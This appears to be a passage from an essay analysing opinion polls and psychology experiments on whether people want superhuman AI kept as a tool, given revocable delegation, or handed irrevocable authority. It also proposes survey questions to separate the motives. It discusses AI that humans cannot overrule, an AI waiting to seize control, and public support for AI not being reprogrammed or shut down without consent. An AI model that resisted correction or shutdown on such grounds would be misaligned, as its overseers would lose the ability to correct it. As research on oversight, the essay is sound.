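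| Wide delegation that humans can revoke | 83% in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey agreed that people should choose what to delegate | 63% told Pew that AI would never earn enough trust to make important decisions for them | A tool, for the same reason |
| Authority that humans can't revoke | 11% in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey preferred more independence for AI | 86% in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey wanted a guaranteed off switch | Revocable delegation, because independence need not be permanent |

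Irrevocable authority has the least support, and even the 11% may not have wanted it. The statement they chose relied on monitoring and quick fixes for safety, and people can only fix an AI they can still change. However, none of the polls gave respondents a reason to want irrevocable authority, so the results don't show how many people would accept it after hearing a good argument.

The polls can't show whether people would rather have a tool or revocable delegation. Under revocable delegation, an AI might diagnose patients and prescribe drugs by itself, while a doctor could cancel any prescription. A respondent who agreed that humans should be able to override AI might support or oppose this. The results that most clearly favor a tool are about today's AI and decisions about individuals, so they may not apply to a superhuman AI that manages a power grid.

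It is also hard to separate people who want superhuman AI only as a tool from people who don't want it at all. Voters preferred safety standards to a temporary ban, which suggests that many would accept superhuman AI under some conditions. But the standards were supposed to stop AI from evading human control, so these voters may have been choosing AI that remains a tool.

One arrangement can also turn into another without anyone choosing it. If an AI ran a country's hospitals for forty years, most of the people who knew how to do the work without it would have retired. The government might still have the legal right to shut the AI down and a working switch, but using it would kill thousands of patients, so the delegation would be close to irrevocable in practice. Anthis and colleagues mention the risk that people give up control absent-mindedly, and note that a gradual loss could be especially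 hard to pre-empt. Someone who supports an off switch hasn't said whether people should keep the skills they would need to manage after using it.

### Two reasons to want control

People may want control, such as an off switch, to protect against the harm AI would do, or because they value deciding for themselves. Those who value deciding may want humans to run their own affairs even if an AI would run them better.

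The difference can be written as a simple inequality. Let H be the harm a person expects if humans have the final say, and A the harm they expect if AI has it. Let v be the extra harm they would put up with so that humans decide. They prefer human control when

H − A < v

For someone who cares only about harm, v is zero. As long as AI is more dangerous than human decision-making, A is larger than H, so the left side is negative and people want human control whatever their v. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI later becomes safer, so that human control would lead to 1,500 deaths a year and AI control to 1,000. Someone with a v of zero would then hand control to AI, but someone who would accept up to 2,000 extra deaths a year to keep humans in charge would not.

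People with the two motives wouldn't start to disagree as soon as AI passed a safety test. No test is perfect, and a cautious person would keep an off switch as insurance if doing so had no downside. They would clearly disagree only when human control made the results worse. Many people presumably have both motives, and some would count being ruled by a machine as a harm in itself.

Support for waiting until superhuman AI is "proven safe and controllable" doesn't show whether people mainly fear harm or mainly want to keep control, because the condition satisfies both motives. To find out which matters more, a pollster would have to describe an AI that was safe but not controllable, or one that was controllable but less safe. None of the conditions in the polls does this.

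Ratings of reasons not to develop superhuman AI don't separate concern about extinction from concern about AI replacing human decision-making either. Adults in the 2025 survey rated the two reasons almost equally (66% and 65%), and both ratings rise with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette reports 79% and 75% among people who scored high on its knowledge test, 65% for both among moderate scorers, and 48% and 49% among low scorers.

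Respondents rated each reason separately and never had to give up one thing to get the other, so the ratings don't show that people value human decision-making about as much as survival. Someone who cares only about harm could object to AI replacing human decisions because they expect it to decide badly, and someone who cares mostly about human decision-making would also object to extinction because it would end human decision-making.

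In the AIMS survey, agreement that AIs should be subservient had no clear link to how risky people thought AI was. People may therefore want subservient AIs for reasons other than fear, but the evidence is weak because respondents who agree with almost any statement could have obscured a real link.

### Would people give up human control for better results?

Psychologists Bigman and Gray tested something close to this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), which reports nine studies on whether people accept machines that decide matters of life and death. They recruited Americans and Canadians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated whether it was appropriate for a human or a machine to make a decision, whether that human or machine should be the one to make it, and whether they should be forbidden from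 making it. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5 (most acceptable).

Participants in one study read that a car had hit a boy and damaged his spine. Surgery could save him from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Half of the participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and the other half that a computer system did. In both versions, the surgery succeeded. Participants gave the doctor an average rating of 3.43 and the computer 2.71.

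A study about a missile strike on a suspected terrorist varied both the decision-maker and the result. In one version the strike killed the suspect and slightly injured some bystanders, and in the other it missed him and killed four children. Averaged over both results, an army officer scored 3.53 as the decision-maker and a computer scored 1.90, a gap of 1.63. Averaged over both decision-makers, the gap between the good and bad results was 0.71, so the decision-maker affected scores more than twice as much as the result did. Participants had read that the computer totally lacked compassion, which could have widened the gap between it and the officer. But in a separate study of the failed strike without that description, the officer still scored 2.77 and the computer 1.65.

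Bigman and Gray take the successful cases as evidence that people object to machine decisions even when the outcome is good. That's fair, but the objection could still be about harm. A machine that gets one operation right might get the next one wrong, so a fearful person could reasonably object to it even after a lucky success.

Their last study deals with this better because it gave success rates. Its 201 participants chose between a doctor and a computer. Among those told that both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% picked the computer. Among those told that the doctor succeeded 75% of the time and the computer 95%, 72% did. Bigman and Gray cite a similar finding by another team.

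Nearly everyone had a v above zero in the inequality, since they chose the human when the results were equal. Many may have had only a slight preference, because there was no option for people who didn't mind. For most people, v was smaller than a 20-point difference in success. The other 28% chose the doctor even though the doctor failed five times as often. They may have cared a great deal about a human deciding, or not believed the numbers.

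People reacted differently when they didn't compare the two directly. In another version, 409 participants each judged only a doctor or only the computer, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. They also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The higher rate made no detectable difference to how acceptable they found either one. A poll that describes a highly accurate AI without comparing it to a less accurate human might miss people's willingness to hand decisions to it.

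Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide. This resembles the Quinnipiac result on medical scans, in which most people wanted to combine a human with a more accurate AI.

### Objections to machines as such

Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem unable to think fully or to feel. This is a third reason for human control, besides fear of harm and the wish to decide for oneself. Someone might believe that only a being who understands suffering should choose between lives, just as they might not want a brilliant but callous surgeon on an ethics committee.

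If so, opposition could weaken as AI comes to seem more like a mind. The main AIMS surveys asked people to rate several of AI's mental abilities from 0 to 100. Anthis and colleagues report that the average rating rose from 62.7 in 2021 to 67.1 in 2023 for thinking analytically, and from 33.7 to 36.5 for having feelings.

But making a machine more human-like doesn't necessarily make it more acceptable. Bigman and Gray had some participants hear HealthComp speak with an expressive voice and describe its emotions, while others heard a flat voice that denied having any. Participants rated the expressive version as more able to feel, but the acceptability scores were 2.43 and 2.29, a difference that could easily be chance. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions* describes a University of Helsinki study in which participants read about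 a human, an ordinary-looking robot or one of two human-like robots facing a dilemma where any choice would harm someone. They judged the human-like robots' decisions to be less ethical than the same decisions by a human or the ordinary robot.

The Helsinki study doesn't necessarily contradict Bigman and Gray, even though people didn't mark down the ordinary robot in the same way. The Helsinki researchers asked about the decision, while Bigman and Gray asked who should make it. A person can think that a robot made the right choice and still believe that it shouldn't have been the one to choose.

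### How much is deciding worth?

Economists have tried to measure v in money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) first found the terms on which each participant was only just willing to hand a decision to someone else. The same people then valued two gambles that left them nothing to decide, one with the payoffs from keeping the decision and one with the payoffs from handing it over. If they cared only about payoffs, they should have valued the two gambles equally. Most put a higher value on the gamble with the payoffs from handing it over, which means they had demanded extra compensation for giving up the decision.

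For example, with invented amounts, keeping a decision might have been worth £10 to someone who refused to hand it over until doing so was worth £12. Making the decision themselves was then worth £2 to them. Because participants had real money at stake, this is better evidence of a wish to decide than an opinion poll, where people lose no money by their answers.

It's less clear how far the result applies to control of AI. Participants were deciding about their own project, and the alternative was letting another person decide. Human control of a superhuman AI would be collective, and one citizen among millions would decide very little whether or not AI had the final say. In a later experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly valued decision rights much less than individuals did, often at close to zero, while teams that had conflicts valued them very highly. Countries have many conflicts,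 so this doesn't settle which way the public would lean.

Even a small amount of control may satisfy people. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. This is mildly encouraging for revocable delegation, since people might accept an AI that did nearly everything as long as they could intervene a little. It's also concerning, because people might feel in charge of a superhuman AI when their influence was too small to matter. The experiments don't show why people wanted to adjust the forecasts. People may have enjoyed having a say or expected to correct mistakes.

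Human control can also conflict with people's control over their own lives. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses a paper by Laakasuo which suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to respect a patient's autonomy. If this finding is reliable, a caveat the institute itself makes, some people who value deciding for themselves might sometimes prefer an AI that protects their choices to an official who overrules them.

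All of these experiments are a long way from superhuman AI. Bigman and Gray's participants imagined a statistical program making one decision about a stranger, not an AI with lasting authority over a society. A computer that succeeds at 95% of operations is only somewhat better than the doctor, and people could understand what it was trying to do. With superhuman AI, people might have to give up control over goals as well as methods, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. They could therefore be much less willing to hand over control than the 72% suggests.

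But experience could make people more willing to give AI control. In experiments, people were more accepting of computers making moral decisions if they had already encountered computers doing that kind of task. Nobody has lived alongside a superhuman AI, so today's preferences may poorly predict those of people who grow up with one.

### For how long?

None of the main polls specifies how long human control should last. A voter who agrees that AI "must stay under human control" might mean for the next ten years, until AI has earned more trust, or for as long as humans exist. The answers are compatible with a transition, over several generations, to irrevocable AI authority, but they are not evidence that people want one.

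The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about a lasting arrangement in a much older survey, from 2017, which accompanied Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. It asked, "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" It asked separately whether people wanted superintelligence at all, so someone who opposed building it could still say who should control it. According to Tegmark, respondents also chose between 12 scenarios for the coming millennia, some with superintelligence and some without. In one of the book's scenarios, humans confine a superintelligence and make it work for them. In another, it rules society benevolently. Because respondents chose to take part, the survey is now useful mainly for its questions, which later pollsters mostly haven't repeated.

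An irrevocable decision would also bind future generations, who never had a vote on it. A truly permanent prohibition would bind them too, but a later government could repeal a law, whereas it couldn't take power back from an AI that was able to refuse.

### Wanting control and expecting to lose it

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56% of the experts it canvassed thought that, by 2035, AI systems would not be designed to let humans easily control most technology-aided decisions about their lives, while 44% thought they would be. The experts were not a scientific sample. They were also giving predictions rather than preferences, so the 56% includes people who dreaded that future as well as any who welcomed it.

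Members of the public can also oppose building superhuman AI and still expect someone to build it. Among high scorers on Bryson Gillette's knowledge test, 72% opposed building it under current conditions and 77% expected someone to develop it, so at least 49% must have held both views.

Expectations can also change which arrangement people choose. Someone who would like a superhuman tool but believes nobody could control it might sensibly answer "never" when asked whether to build superhuman AI. So some of the 30% who gave that answer may object to superhuman AI as such, while others might choose a tool if they thought it could be controlled. Asking people to assume that control would work could help separate the two groups, but only if they believed it.

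### Control and concern for AI

People who want to control AI may also care about how humans treat it. The 2023 AIMS surveys asked about AI in general and about sentient AI. The percentages exclude people who had no opinion, and the two columns come from different samples.

| Statement | AI in general | Sentient AI |
|---|---|---|
| AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| Physically damaging AIs without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
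| Reprogramming AIs without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| I support granting legal rights to AIs | 26.8% | 37.7% |

Humans can respect an AI and still keep final control over it, just as parents can respect a teenager and still overrule them. Legal rights are a stronger commitment, but humans could repeal them, so the 38% who supported rights for sentient AI weren't necessarily choosing to give it authority that humans can't revoke. A right not to be shut down, however, would directly restrict humans' ability to turn an AI off.

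The result on reprogramming is the hardest to reconcile with human control. Changing an AI's goals is one of the most obvious ways to correct it, yet 45% thought it was wrong to do this to a sentient AI without its consent. The statement made no exception for an AI that had become dangerous, though many people probably would. Even so, if people came to believe that superhuman AI was sentient, a large minority might object to an ordinary method of controlling it.

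One option is not to build such an AI. In the same 2023 survey, 61.5% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. If roughly the same people had opinions on both questions, at least 32% both supported the ban and thought sentient AI deserved respect. Some of them may have wanted the ban for the AI's sake.

In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more cautious about AI development generally cared less about the treatment of AI. So a coalition for human control could include people who fear AI and people who worry about mistreating it, and the two groups might disagree strongly once a superhuman AI existed.

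### Questions that would separate the motives

Pollsters could learn more by making respondents choose between safety and control. For example:

> Scientists have designed two superhuman AI systems. System A is extremely unlikely to cause serious harm, but nobody could ever overrule it or shut it down. People could overrule System B or shut it down at any time, but it is twice as likely to cause serious harm. Which would you prefer? System A, System B, neither, or not sure?

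People who chose System A would be putting safety ahead of control, while those who chose System B would be accepting more risk to keep humans in charge, unless they didn't believe the claims about System A, which the pollster should ask about afterwards. People who chose "Neither" would be rejecting superhuman AI even when one version is very safe and another is controllable. The pollster could also tell one randomly chosen group that System B was five times as likely as System A to cause harm, and another that it was fifty times as likely. If support for System B was hardly lower in the second group, that would suggest people either valued control for its own sake or weren't paying attention to the numbers.

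Another question could test whether people want to decide for themselves or just don't want a machine to decide:

> For 20 years, a superhuman AI has run your country's hospitals. Independent researchers agree that when the government overruled it, more patients died. Should the government keep the power to overrule it? Yes, always; yes, but only in emergencies; no; or not sure?

Someone who cared only about harm, and believed the researchers, would have little reason to answer "always" but might still choose "emergencies" as insurance against a failure nobody had seen yet. The pollster could ask half the sample the same question about a foreign panel of doctors instead of the AI. If people were equally unwilling to give up the power to overrule the doctors, that would suggest they value their country's right to decide. If they objected only to the AI, they would be more worried about machines,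 either because they fear a hidden danger or think a machine shouldn't make such decisions.

A third question would ask about the arrangements directly and include a period of time:

> Suppose a superhuman AI had served people safely for 100 years. What should happen in the next century? People should stop using it; it should advise while people make the decisions; it should make many decisions, but people should be able to take that power back; it should make some decisions that people can't overturn; or not sure?

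Half the sample would read "10 years" instead of "100 years". If more people chose wide delegation after a century of safety than after a decade, some of the demand for control would depend on AI's record. If the shares were about the same, people would either have a lasting preference for human control or doubt that any safety record could be long enough. Most people who still wanted AI only to advise after a century would probably value human decisions for their own sake, though a few might suspect that the AI was waiting for a chance to take control.

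Respondents would need to understand these scenarios and accept them for the sake of argument, which is hard in an online survey. In Bigman and Gray's study of the successful operation, 25 of 239 participants couldn't correctly say who had made the decision or how the surgery turned out. Pollsters asking about a century of superhuman AI would need similar checks and should report how many people failed them.
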